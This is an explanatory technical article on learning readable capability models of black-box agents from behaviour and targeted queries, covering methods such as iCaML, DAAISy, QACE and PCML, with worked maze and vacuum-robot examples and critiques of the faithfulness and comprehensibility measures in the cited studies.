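# Learning readable models of an agent from its behaviour, and the trade-off between faithfulness and comprehensibility

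## What it means to learn a readable model of an agent

A readable model of an agent is a short description, fitted to the agent's behaviour, that lets a person work out what the agent will or can do. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot that fetches and carries, or an assistant built on a language model. Many such agents run on neural networks, and nobody can read a network's learned numbers as a set of rules. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, add that users of an autonomous system mostly did not design it, may have no access to its software, and may find that further learning has changed it. A person can instead watch or test the agent and fit a compact model to the results. The model may be a list of rules, a decision tree, a short program or a diagram. It is always separate from the agent and can describe it incorrectly.

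In planning, a person or a planning program uses the model to pick tasks the agent can carry out and put them in a workable order. In explanation, people use the model to describe, in familiar terms, why the agent did one thing rather than another. Safety checking means searching the model for circumstances in which the agent would do harm, before the agent encounters them.

### An agent in a small maze

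An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment, step by step. Take a robot in a maze of 27 square cells:

```
      G
      .
      .
      D             .
      .             .
      .             .
. . . B . . . K . . A
                    .
                    .
                    .
                    .
                    .
                    .
                    S
```

The robot starts at S, facing up the page, and its task is to reach G. K marks a key, which the robot picks up by entering that cell. D is a locked door that the robot can enter only if it has the key. A and B are junctions. At each step the robot has four actions: forward, left, right and back. Each action turns the robot in that direction, relative to the way it is facing, and moves it one cell. If a wall or the locked door blocks the move, nothing changes.

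A state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next. For the robot, this is its cell, the direction it faces and whether it holds the key, so there are at most 27 × 4 × 2 = 216 states. The policy is the rule, usually hidden, by which the robot picks its next action in each state. Textbooks write π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in state s. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, call a policy deterministic if it gives a single action for each state, and stochastic if it gives a probability for each action. The robot's policy is deterministic. On its usual trip, it goes forward seven steps, turns left at A, goes forward six, turns right at B and goes forward another five. Other policies depend on more than the current state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a policy over the whole history of observations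 and actions, and the task, because an agent with only a partial view may need its past to work out where it is.

A trace is a record of the states an agent passed through and, where available, the actions it took. One trip through the maze gives a trace of 20 steps. The robot is a black box to anyone who can run and observe it but does not inspect its internals. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) treats its agents as black boxes, but assumes that researchers can give them tasks and have a simulator that can reset the environment, return it to any earlier state and list the available actions. This access provides much more information than logs of past behaviour alone.

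### Policy, capabilities and world model

"A model of the robot" could describe what the robot does, what it can bring about, or how the maze responds to its actions. These descriptions look quite different, even for the same robot.

A model of the policy gives an action for each state: go left at A, right at B, and forward everywhere else on the route. It predicts the agent's next step but doesn't represent keys or goals.

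A model of the robot's capabilities leaves out the steps. A capability is a result that an agent can bring about with its own planning or policy, as opposed to a single primitive action. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) illustrates the difference with a video game in which the actions are keystrokes and defeating the monster is a capability. A user learns very little from a list of keystrokes about whether the agent can defeat the monster. In the maze, the robot can reach G from S. Suppose it can also reach G from any other cell if it holds the key, but in training it always had the key by the time it passed B, so its policy between B and D is to go forward whether or not it has the key. If it is placed there without the key, it will push against the locked door forever. Reaching G from that spot without the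 key is therefore not one of its capabilities, although a person with the same four actions could turn back, collect the key and get through.

A world model describes how the environment responds to actions. In the maze, it includes the facts that entering K yields the key and that going forward at the locked door changes nothing. Formally, it describes the transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model as any approximation of this function whose error stays within a fixed bound. If the robot's wheels slipped one time in ten, the true probability that "forward" moves it along a corridor would be 0.9, and a model that estimated 0.85 would have an error of 0.05. Zhu's looser definition includes any learned representation of an environment's structure,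 state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu stresses that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

An agent may hold a world model explicitly, as a component it uses for planning, or only implicitly, in the way its policy fits the environment. This makes some behaviour hard to interpret. The robot that pushes at the locked door may contain a mistaken world model in which the door opens without a key, or its policy may take no account of keys, and the trace is the same in both cases.

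An agent's capabilities depend on both its policy and its environment. Retraining the robot to go back for the key would give it a new capability in the same maze, and removing the door would give it the same capability without retraining. For this reason, Bramblett and colleagues treat learning world models as a separate problem from their own. Even an accurate model of primitive actions omits the agent's planning, so a user cannot learn from it what the agent can achieve.

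### Vocabulary, preconditions and effects

A description in terms of 216 states is hard to read, and a video game, whose states are screens of pixels, has vastly more. A readable model therefore needs a vocabulary, which is a set of concepts that are each true or false in a given state. In the maze, the hall is the cells before the doorway, and the store is the doorway and everything beyond it. We can start with three concepts: "the robot is in the hall", "the robot is in the store" and "the robot holds the key".

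An abstraction function maps each detailed state to the concepts that are true in it, so the 216 states shrink to four descriptions. Robot engineers do the same thing. In *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics*, Wertheim and Brafman (2025) describe a planner that works with the location "kitchen" while the robot's navigation code needs x and y coordinates.

With a vocabulary in hand, one can describe an action or a capability by its precondition, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and its effect, which is what changes afterwards. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning programs can read. As Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise explain in *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (2025), a PDDL model consists of two files: a domain file with the concepts and actions, and a problem file with the objects, the initial state and the goal.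 An entry in the domain file for one of the robot's capabilities might look like this:

```
(:action go-through-door
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?from)
                     (door-between ?from ?to)
                     (has-key))
  :effect (and (robot-in ?to)
               (not (robot-in ?from))))
```

The terms with question marks are placeholders. With the hall and the store filled in, the entry means that if the robot is in the hall, a door leads from the hall to the store, and the robot holds the key, then the robot can reach a state in which it is in the store and no longer in the hall. Anything not listed in the effect stays the same, so the robot still has the key. The notation uses the word "action" even when an entry covers a dozen or more steps, as this one does.

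This entry is too strict. The robot also gets into the store from S, where it has no key, because it picks the key up on the way. Deleting `(has-key)` would be worse, since the entry would then guarantee success for a robot that stands between B and D without the key. Both situations have the same description in this vocabulary ("in the hall", no key), so no precondition written in it can distinguish them. One remedy is to add a concept, such as "the robot is between B and D". Another is to attach probabilities to the possible effects and give up the guarantee. Even before learning starts, the choice of vocabulary limits how accurate the model can be.

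### Learning by watching and learning by testing

*Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) makes the usual distinction between passive and active learning. A passive learner must generalise from a finite set of examples it is given, while an active learner may choose which questions to ask.

Suppose a passive learner has the traces of a hundred trips, all starting from S. In every trip, the robot is holding the key and facing up the page when it enters D. The traces don't show which of these the doorway requires, and a learner that turns every regularity into a precondition will end up with spurious ones. Verma's main criticism of passive methods in *Data Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Black-Box Taskable AI Systems* (2024) is that they never intervene and so are prone to learning faulty models. An active learner would put the robot in front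 of D without the key and see what happens.

Such a test is a query, chosen so that the response rules out some candidate models. In *Asking the Right Questions*, a query consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent runs the plan in a simulator, and the response records how many steps it completed and what state it ended in. A good query eliminates a large share of the candidates at once, which matters because their number grows quickly with the number of concepts. For a given capability, the precondition may require a concept to be true, require it to be false or omit it, and the effect may make it true, make it false or leave it unchanged. Two of these nine combinations are redundant because the effect makes the concept true or false when the precondition already requires it to be so. Seven remain for each concept, so the three concepts of the maze allow 7³ = 343 descriptions of a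 single capability. Verma and colleagues' example, with two actions and five concepts, allows 7¹⁰, or about 280 million.

Testing has limits too. The classic theory of active learning assumes a teacher who can say both whether a particular example fits and whether a proposed model is correct as a whole. With most real systems, the learner can test only particular examples, so it has to use random sampling to check the whole model. Watching can sometimes be enough. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, give conditions under which traces alone, even with partial information about states and actions, are enough to recover a planning model equivalent to the hidden one that produced them. The passive learner in the maze has difficulty because the hundred trips it observed are all alike. Traces that included some arrivals at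 D without the key would remove that difficulty.

### Faithfulness and comprehensibility

Faithfulness is how closely the learned model matches the agent's behaviour. For models of a policy, the common measure is the fidelity score, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the model and the original policy output the same action. Models of capabilities need a different measure, such as the gap between the predicted and actual probabilities of each outcome.

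*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses "fidelity" for explanations that single out important features or moments. Researchers remove those and measure how far the agent's performance drops. A high fidelity score doesn't mean that a model is good at the task, since a perfect copy of a bad robot scores 100%. As Eshbaugh points out in *Faithful to What?* (2025), fidelity measures agreement with the system under study, not with the task that the system is supposed to do.

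The fidelity score can mislead even about the agent itself. On its usual trip, the robot spends 18 of its 20 steps in corridors and two at junctions. A model whose only rule is to go forward agrees with the robot at every corridor step and at neither junction, so its fidelity is 90%. But if this model controlled the robot, the robot would pass A, run into the dead end above and stay there, never reaching G.

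One problem is that the score counts all states equally, although two of them decide the whole trip. Another is that the states came from the robot's own trips, and the robot never enters the dead end. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, distinguish between training a copy on the states that the expert visits and training it on the states that the copy visits, with the expert's actions as the right answers in both cases. A copy can also be scored on either set of states. Suppose the one-rule model drives for 20 steps, and each step is compared with what the robot would have done there. Suppose also that the robot would turn back at once if it were heading up the dead end. Then the model agrees with the robot in the seven cells before A, but disagrees at A and at all twelve steps that follow. Its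 fidelity is 7 out of 20, or 35%, and falls further the longer the run lasts. A simpler check is to count how often the model reaches G when it takes the robot's place.

A finite sample can't show that a model always matches the agent unless it covers every state. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts fidelity on a finite set of points with functional equivalence, where the model and the original give the same output on every input in the domain of interest. For example, a three-rule model that goes left at A, right at B and forward everywhere else matches the robot on all 20 steps of the usual trip and reaches G. It is not equivalent to the robot, because it would go forward in the dead ends, where the robot turns back.

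Comprehensibility is how well people can predict, check or use the agent with the help of the model. There is no agreed way to measure it, but Kohler and colleagues find common ground in simulatability, which has two senses. One is how hard it is for a person to work out the action in a given state by following the model. The other is how hard it is to read through the model as a whole. For example, a person can quickly look up a single action in a complete table of the robot's policy, but would need much longer to get an overall picture from its 216 rows. The most direct test of comprehensibility is to give people a state and the model and ask them which action the agent would take, as Qian and colleagues do. Because such studies are slow and expensive, many researchers instead measure model size, which is the number of rules, nodes, states or lines. Kohler and colleagues also measure the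 time a computer needs to work out one action.

The three-rule model is easy to understand by any of these measures, and it loses no accuracy on the usual trip because the robot's behaviour there is simple. If the robot's choice at A depended on its last ten turns, three rules could not reproduce it, so a model that short would be less faithful.

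## Describing what a game-playing agent can do by testing it

In a simple video game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, the player is a hero named Link who moves around a grid. Link must defeat a monster named Ganon and collect a key, in either order, and then escape through a locked door. Suppose a program plays as Link and a user wants to know what it can do. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities*, Verma and colleagues present a method for finding this out and describing it in the user's own terms, without inspecting the program.

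### Why a list of keystrokes is not enough

The program can press five keys. W, A, S and D turn Link or move him one cell, and E attacks Ganon, picks up the key or opens the door, depending on which is next to Link. Single keystrokes are too fine-grained to show whether the program will get past Ganon, because defeating him may take two keystrokes or twenty, in an order that depends on where Link starts. The keystrokes are also the same for every program that plays this game, however well it plays.

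For this game, the method produces six capabilities: go next to Ganon, go next to the key, go next to the door, defeat Ganon, pick up the key and open the door. The learned entry for defeating Ganon looks like this when laid out by concept:

| Concept | In the precondition | In the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The monster is alive | positive | negative |
| The player is in cell 1 | positive | absent |
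| The monster is in cell 2 | positive | negative |
| The player is next to the monster | positive | negative |
| Cell 2 is empty | absent | positive |
| The player has the key | absent | absent |

"Positive" means the capability requires the concept to be true or makes it true, "negative" means it requires the concept to be false or makes it false, and "absent" means the concept isn't in the entry. The key is absent, so Link doesn't need it to defeat Ganon and doesn't gain or lose it by doing so. The player, the monster and the two cells are placeholders, so one entry covers a fight anywhere on the grid. The algorithm names the entry "c4", and a person has to recognise it as "defeat Ganon".

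### From traces to candidate capabilities

The algorithm, iCaML ("interactive Capability Model Learning"), needs the agent, a simulator of the game and the user's vocabulary. Each concept in the vocabulary comes with a small test for whether it is true in a given simulator state. *User-Driven Capability Assessment of Taskable AI Systems* (Srivastava and Verma, 2025) lists one more input, a sampler that produces a detailed simulator state to fit a description written in the vocabulary.

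The vocabulary for the Zelda-like game covers where things are, which cells are empty or contain walls, whether Link has the key, whether Ganon is alive, what Link is next to and whether he has escaped. It has no concept for the direction Link faces, even though he must face Ganon to defeat him (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021, *Learning User-Interpretable Descriptions of Black-Box AI System Capabilities*, an extended version of the same work).

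First, the algorithm gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and records a trace of the states the agent passes through. Suppose in one trace Link is standing next to Ganon but facing away from him. The agent turns Link round and presses E, and Ganon disappears. This part of the trace contains three detailed states: Link facing away from Ganon, Link facing Ganon, and Link next to an empty cell.

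The algorithm then rewrites the states in the user's vocabulary. The first two states differ only in the way Link is facing, so their descriptions are identical and the algorithm drops the repeat. The remaining transition, from a state with a living Ganon next to Link to a state without Ganon, becomes a candidate capability. In Srivastava and Verma's example, Link next steps into the cell that Ganon has vacated, which adds a second candidate. Every step to a new cell counts as a transition because the vocabulary records Link's cell. Users can specify which properties they care about to keep the list manageable.

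Comparing the states before and after a transition gives a first draft of the capability's effects. Any concept that became true is a positive effect, and any that became false is a negative one. The comparison reveals much less about preconditions, because a single success can only rule some out. If Ganon was alive beforehand, the capability can't require him to be defeated already, and if Link had no key, it can't require the key.

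At this stage the draft concerns one monster in one particular cell. The algorithm numbers the objects in the order the description mentions them and replaces each with a placeholder. It then merges drafts that have the same preconditions and effects.

The algorithm uses tests to fill the gaps that remain in the merged drafts. The drafts don't show whether Ganon had to be alive or merely happened to be. They can also miss effects, because the trace shows no change when a capability makes a concept true that was already true.

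### Choosing questions that split the candidates

There are far too many possible descriptions to check one by one. The entry for defeating Ganon has four placeholders, and filling them into the vocabulary gives twelve concepts, such as "the monster is in cell 1" and "there is a wall in cell 2". Each concept has seven possible combinations of precondition and effect, so this one capability has 7¹², or nearly 14 billion, possible descriptions. For six capabilities of this size, there would be more than 10⁶⁰ ways to describe the whole set.

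The agent interrogation algorithm, which Verma and colleagues introduced in *Asking the Right Questions*, avoids this problem by settling one slot at a time. A slot is the place of one concept in the precondition or effect of one action, so twelve concepts give only 24 slots per action. For each slot, the algorithm makes three versions of the description so far, with the concept positive, negative or absent, and compares them in pairs. Discarding a version also rules out every description that could have been built from it, which is three descriptions once the next slot is added, nine after the one following, and so on.

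To compare two versions, the algorithm needs a starting state and a plan for which they predict different results. It treats the search for this plan as a planning problem, which an ordinary planning program can solve. The problem tracks both versions at once, and its goal is to reach a point where only one of them allows the next action, or where they lead to different states. Verma and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution exactly when a query of this kind can tell the two versions apart.

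One example is a delivery robot that loads a package into a truck. In one version of the loading action, the package is no longer at the depot afterwards, while in the other it is both in the truck and still at the depot. Both versions allow the robot to load the package, but their final states differ, so loading it once is enough to reject one of them.

A plan that the agent can't complete is less informative, because the cause may be a precondition that the algorithm hasn't considered yet. The algorithm then looks for a stored state in which the agent can carry out the failed action, and varies the concepts one at a time to see which ones matter. If no query can distinguish two versions, it keeps both, since they make the same predictions. When the agent's true behaviour fits this form of description, the algorithm always finishes, and every model it returns is functionally equivalent to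 the agent's.

Verma and colleagues tested this algorithm on agents that ran hidden models from ten standard planning benchmarks. The smallest, Gripper, has 30 slots and took 17 queries. The benchmark based on the card game Freecell has 2,000 slots and took the most queries, 535. In two further tests, the agents reported states as images, and hand-written classifiers translated the images into concepts. The algorithm recovered the correct models there too, but one of them, Doors, took 252 queries on average even though it has only 40 slots.

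They also compared the algorithm with FAMA, a program that learns from traces it is given. FAMA sometimes reached a nearly correct model sooner, but its accuracy went up and down as more traces arrived because it kept including accidental regularities in its preconditions. This makes it hard to know when to stop adding traces. FAMA received random three-step traces, and it might have done better with better-chosen ones.

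### Testing whether Ganon must be alive

The interrogation algorithm assumes that it has a list of the agent's actions and that its vocabulary can distinguish any two states of the simulator. Neither assumption holds for the Zelda-like game. The capabilities come from the traces instead, and the agent cannot interpret a step such as "defeat Ganon", so it cannot follow a plan made of such steps. The algorithm cannot translate the plan into keystrokes either, because the right keystrokes depend on the situation.

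iCaML therefore converts each plan into a series of waypoints. It uses the draft descriptions to work out what should be true after each capability, and picks a detailed game state that fits. It then gives the agent one pair of neighbouring waypoints at a time and records whether the agent, with its own planning or policy, gets from the first to the second. It stops at the first failure.

Take the slot for "the monster is alive" in the precondition of c4. One version requires Ganon to be alive, and another requires him not to be. For the query, the algorithm picks a state in which Link is next to a living Ganon, and a second state that is the same except that Ganon is gone. The agent succeeds in getting from one to the other. That would be impossible if the capability required Ganon not to be alive, so the algorithm discards the negative version. (If a trace already contains such a victory,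 it has ruled this version out and the algorithm can skip the query.)

A version that doesn't require Ganon to be alive also fits this result. To reject it, the algorithm would need to put Link next to a defeated Ganon who is still in his cell. That doesn't happen in normal play, because a defeated Ganon leaves the grid. Requiring Ganon to be alive therefore adds nothing to requiring him to be in cell 2, and a user can rely on either version.

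### What the theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove three main properties of the learned model. Maximal consistency means that the model fits all the observed traces, and that adding any precondition or effect would contradict a trace that some agent compatible with the observations could produce. Realizability means that in every detailed game state where a capability's precondition holds, some sequence of keystrokes brings about its effect. Completeness means that if every possible transition has some chance of appearing in the traces, the probability of discovering every capability that the vocabulary can express approaches 1 as the number of traces grows without limit.

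The proofs assume that the game is deterministic, that the agent can observe the whole state and that the environment stays the same. To meet these conditions, Verma and colleagues modified the games, for instance by making the monsters stand still. Agents that keep learning, or whose actions have random outcomes, need other methods.

A further assumption is local connectivity, which means that if two detailed states have the same description in the user's vocabulary, the agent can get from either one to the other by pressing keys. This is why the vocabulary doesn't need a concept for the direction Link is facing. If he is facing left and the agent presses W, he turns to face up without leaving his cell. The agent can therefore always correct his direction, and a query that starts with him facing one way is informative about all four directions.

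Suppose, though, that Link's sword could break and the vocabulary had no concept for this. A state with a broken sword would have the same description as one with a sound sword, but no keystroke would repair the sword. A successful query with a sound sword would then produce an entry that predicts victory with a broken one as well. The maze from the previous section also violates local connectivity. "In the hall, without the key" describes cells on both sides of K, but the robot can't cross between them without picking up the key.

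The vocabulary must also be able to express the capabilities without ambiguity. The maze's three concepts could not do this for going through the door, and more queries won't make up for a missing concept. These conditions are hard to check for a real black box, because someone would need to know how its detailed states relate to one another.

Even when all the assumptions hold, realizability guarantees only that some sequence of primitive actions exists, whether or not the agent would choose it. This makes no difference for an agent that searches exhaustively, because it will find a sequence if there is one, but it can matter a great deal for an agent with a fixed policy. For example, the maze robot that reaches the locked door without the key keeps pushing at the door. "Reach the store with the key" would still count as realizable from that spot, because some sequence of moves would take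 the robot back to the key and then into the store. The queries do test what the agent's own policy achieves, but only from the detailed states that the sampler picks. Extending the results to all other states relies on local connectivity, which also concerns which keystrokes are possible, not which ones the policy would choose.

The completeness result is also of limited practical use because it gives no estimate of how many capabilities are still missing after a finite number of traces. An agent may have a harmful capability that it rarely uses. The learned model would omit it without warning, and a safety check that relied on the model would miss it.

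Any error in the simulator can end up in the learned model, so Verma and colleagues suggest formally verifying simulators. But with a simulator, developers can let outsiders test an agent without revealing its software. *Data-Efficient Paradigms for Personalized Assessment of Taskable AI Systems*, a 2024 dissertation that brings this line of work together, lists low demands on the AI system as one of its four aims because manufacturers might otherwise refuse to support outside assessment.

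### Four games and two kinds of agent

Besides the Zelda-like game, Verma and colleagues used three others from the same collection of simple grid games. In Cook-Me-Pasta, the player combines ingredients in the right order, and some of them may be locked away. In Escape, the player pushes blocks into holes to clear a path to a piece of cheese. In Snowman, the player carries three pieces to a goal cell, one at a time, and stacks them in order. For each game and each grid size, the researchers generated a random instance and used one of its solutions, not always the best, as the starting trace.

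The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Search agents used A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to look for a route between waypoints. Policy agents followed rules the researchers had written by hand.

The number of queries rose with the size of the grid in all four games, because a larger grid has more cells that can fill the placeholders. Policy agents almost always needed more queries than search agents. Many waypoints didn't lie on any route that the policy would take, so many of those queries failed. But each query took less time, because a policy agent only follows its rules while a search agent explores the possible states. Verma and colleagues plot these results as curves without giving the numbers. They have released their code, though most of it is undocumented.

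Neither kind of agent was a trained neural network, although game-playing networks are among the black boxes that motivate the work. A hand-written policy is likely to behave more consistently than a trained one, which may succeed from one position and fail from another that looks the same to the user. The experiments do not test how the method handles such inconsistency.

The evidence that the learned models are accurate is weaker than the theorems might suggest. In the extended version, Verma and colleagues explain that they had no true model of the agents to compare with, so they checked whether every transition in the observed traces matched one of the learned capabilities. They found no exceptions, but the check was easy to pass because the algorithm had built the capabilities from those same transitions. A harder test would start the agent in new states and compare what it achieves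 with what the model predicts.

### Do the descriptions help people?

Verma and colleagues recruited 108 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly divided them into two equal groups. Everyone read the rules of the Zelda-like game. One group then read descriptions of the five keystrokes, and the other read plain-English descriptions, generated from templates, of the six learned capabilities.

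Participants first chose a short summary of each description from a list, and the survey then used that summary as the description's name. In the capability group, all the participants whose answers counted chose the right summary for four of the six capabilities. For "go next to the door", 91% were right, and the rest chose "go next to the wall". For "pick up the key", 84% were right, and the rest chose "break the key".

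Both groups then answered the same five questions. Each question showed two pictures of the game, and participants chose which of five sequences would take Link from the first situation to the second. The options were sequences of capabilities for the capability group and sequences of keystrokes for the keystroke group. The researchers also included a question that contained its own answer, and they discarded the responses of anyone who got it wrong.

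The analysis covered 41 people in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group. That is 24 fewer than the original 108, but the paper reports 23 exclusions, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusions. The capability group answered all five questions faster on average, and each difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05). This group also gave more correct answers, but that gain is less certain because the main text reports significance tests only for the times.

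Keystrokes are a weak baseline. Reading them means following Link cell by cell and tracking which way he faces, and some answer options were more than a dozen keystrokes long, so part of the time saved may be reading time. The study also had no group that worked from the game's rules alone, or from a plain list of names such as "defeat Ganon" and "open the door". It is therefore hard to know whether the learned preconditions and effects helped people, or whether familiar names for large steps would have been enough.

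The questions also covered only how Link could get from one situation to another. The study didn't measure whether users could recognise the situations in which the program will fail, which they need to do to judge whether it is safe to rely on.

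## Probabilistic capability models of language-model and vision-model agents

iCaML, the algorithm that described Link's capabilities, runs each test once and takes the result as final. That is reasonable for an agent that does the same thing every time. An agent built on a language model may pick up a key on one attempt and wander past it on the next, because a language model normally picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. A single unlucky attempt could then eliminate a correct description. The agent may also change from one day to the next if its developer swaps in a newer model.

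Srivastava and colleagues have since developed three methods that relax these assumptions. DAAISy updates an old description after the agent has changed. QACE attaches probabilities to the outcomes of a capability. PCML also discovers the capabilities and lets the probabilities depend on the situation. It is the only one of the three that its developers tested on language models.

### Updating a description after the agent has changed

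*Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) introduces DAAISy, which looks for the outdated parts of an agent's description and retests only those. In the paper's example, a rover used to collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half charged, but after a software update it waits for a full battery. Mission planners who rely on the old description will schedule samples that the rover can't collect.

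A lost ability is harder to notice than a new one, which shows when the agent does something that the old description rules out. If the rover never takes a sample at half charge, an observer can't tell whether it is unable to or had no reason to. DAAISy therefore needs traces in which the agent took the shortest route it could find between two states. It compares each route with the shortest one under the old description. If the old description gives a shorter route, the agent has lost an ability. In the example, the old route goes straight to sampling, while the rover recharges first. The algorithm finds the first step at which the two routes differ and marks every slot of the old route's action at that step, here sampling, as suspect. It then runs the queries of the agent interrogation algorithm on only the suspect slots.

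Nayyar and colleagues tested this on six planning benchmarks, with one ten-step trace from each agent. The largest benchmark, Rovers, has 402 slots. When the old and new descriptions differed in half of these slots, DAAISy needed 61 queries on average, while interrogation from scratch needed 316 to reach the same accuracy.

The saving comes with some errors. With more than half the slots changed, the updated description was at least 70% accurate in five of the six benchmarks. With every slot changed, it was at least 50% accurate in all six. The errors are in slots that DAAISy did not flag because nothing in the short trace contradicted them, and a user cannot tell these slots from the correct ones. Full interrogation is slower but found the correct model every time, so it is probably the better choice for a safety check after a large update. Nayyar and colleagues do not say how large the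 update must be for full interrogation to be preferable.

DAAISy also assumes a deterministic agent, and its test for lost abilities depends on the agent taking shortest routes. Language-model agents have no mode that guarantees shortest routes, so the test doesn't directly apply to them.

### Counting outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes a café robot that can try to pick up an item if its arm is free, its battery has charge, and it is in the same place as the item. Under these conditions, the robot ends up holding the item with probability 0.7, its battery runs out with probability 0.2, and nothing changes with probability 0.1.

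Each probability in a capability model can take any value between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many possible models. QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation) handles this by first finding which outcomes are possible and then estimating how likely each one is.

The first stage settles one slot at a time, as the interrogation algorithm does. Each query is a small policy, such as "if there is an item on the table and the arm is free, pick it up; if the robot holds an item and isn't at the dishwasher, go there". A fixed plan would be a poor test because the right next step depends on how the last one turned out. A planner that handles uncertain outcomes finds the policy, and the agent carries it out several times (five in the experiments). One success is enough to show that the goal is reachable.

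In the second stage, QACE estimates the probability of each outcome by dividing the number of times it occurred by the number of times the agent used the capability. This requires at least one state in which an observer can tell all the outcomes apart. For example, if a robot presses a switch that sometimes sticks to turn on a light, a tester can't tell whether the switch stuck when the light was already on.

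Verma and colleagues prove that QACE finds exactly the possible outcomes if the agent's true model can be written in the same vocabulary, and that the probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of repetitions grows without limit. To measure the remaining error, they use the variational distance, which averages the gap between the true and the learned probability over a set of test transitions:

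VD = (1 / |D|) × Σ |P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_model(s′ | s, c)|

D is the set of test transitions, each consisting of a starting state s, a capability c and a resulting state s′. If a model assigned the café robot's three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and the test set contained each outcome once, the gaps would be 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The variational distance would be about 0.07.

QACE reached a distance of nearly zero on all five test agents, which were simulated robots, a driving agent and an elevator controller. On four of them, Verma and colleagues compared it with GLIB, a method in which the agent explores by setting itself distant goals. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which that version levelled off. GLIB was slightly faster on a warehouse robot with only two capabilities, one of them deterministic.

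GLIB's models don't fit the formula, so the researchers used a rougher measure for this comparison. They drew one random outcome from the learned model and checked whether it matched the observed one. Even a perfect model often fails this check. For the café robot's pick-up, two independent draws from the true probabilities agree with probability 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54, so a perfect model would have an error of 0.46. The measure can still rank methods, but its absolute values mean little.

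QACE has two restrictions that matter for language-model agents. It needs a list of the agent's capabilities, such as "pick up an item", before it starts. And it gives each capability one precondition and one set of probabilities, so it can't describe an agent that usually succeeds from one part of a room and always fails from another.

### An intent and its conditional effects

PCML removes both restrictions. Bramblett and colleagues posted it as a preprint on 18 December 2025. Co-author YooJung Choi's website still listed it as a preprint in June 2026, so it may not have been peer-reviewed. Verma and colleagues presented QACE, which was peer-reviewed, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2023.

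In PCML, a capability consists of an intent and a set of rules. The intent is the change the user wants, such as a clean room. Each rule has a condition and a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The paper's introductory example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. If the first outcome is a clean room, the second a clean room and a flat battery, and the third no change, then the robot achieves the intent three times in four, but in one of those three cases it is also left stranded. A second rule could give different outcomes for another condition, such as a full dust bin.

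PCML starts with a random walk in the simulator and finds intents from the changes it observes, much as iCaML finds candidate capabilities. It then proposes each change for other objects of the same kind. If a green door opened during the walk, "open the blue door" also becomes a candidate intent.

To learn the rules, PCML gives the agent an intent in many different states and records the results. It groups together states in which the capability had the same set of effects. Each group becomes a rule, and the rule's probabilities are the frequencies of the outcomes within the group.

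### A cautious condition and a generous one

The data show which tested states belong to a rule, but the rule's condition must also determine whether it applies in untested states. PCML therefore keeps a pessimistic model, which applies a rule only in states where the tests have confirmed it, and an optimistic model, which applies it wherever the tests haven't ruled it out.

Take a vacuum cleaner described by three concepts, which allow 2³ = 8 states. To keep the example simple, assume that in any given state cleaning either always works or never does. A tester tries it in three states, and it works in two of them:

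| Battery charged | Bin empty | Floor dry | Test result | Pessimistic condition | Optimistic condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | works | accepts | accepts |
| yes | yes | no | untested | rejects | accepts |
| yes | no | yes | untested | rejects | accepts |
| yes | no | no | works | accepts | accepts |
| no | yes | yes | fails | rejects | rejects |
| no | yes | no | untested | rejects | accepts |
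| no | no | yes | untested | rejects | accepts |
| no | no | no | untested | rejects | accepts |

The pessimistic condition holds in two states and the optimistic one holds in seven. There are 2⁵ = 32 conditions that fit the three tests, one for each choice of which of the five untested states to include.

A person would probably summarise these results as "cleaning works if the battery is charged". This condition is short and fits all three tests, but it accepts four states, two of them untested. It may be false, since the robot could clog when the bin is full and the floor is dry. The pessimistic condition avoids that risk but is longer: "the battery is charged, the bin is empty and the floor is dry, or the battery is charged, the bin is full and the floor is wet". Every success in a new state adds another case to this list. With ten concepts there are 1,024 states, so the list could run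 to hundreds of cases. It becomes shorter only when cases combine. For example, if tests showed that cleaning works in all four states with a charged battery, "the battery is charged" could replace those four cases without losing accuracy.

So the short condition is unsafe here only because it goes beyond the evidence, and more tests could make it safe. But if the robot's real behaviour is irregular, more testing won't produce a short condition that is also correct.

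### Searching for informative tests

PCML looks for tests on which its two models disagree. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can also empty its own bin. If it does so when the battery is charged, the bin is full and the floor is wet, it enters an untested state. In the optimistic model, cleaning can succeed there, while the pessimistic model has no rule that applies. "Empty the bin, then clean" is therefore a useful query. If cleaning works, the pessimistic condition grows to three states, and if it fails, the optimistic condition shrinks to six. Either way, the number of disputed states falls from five to four.

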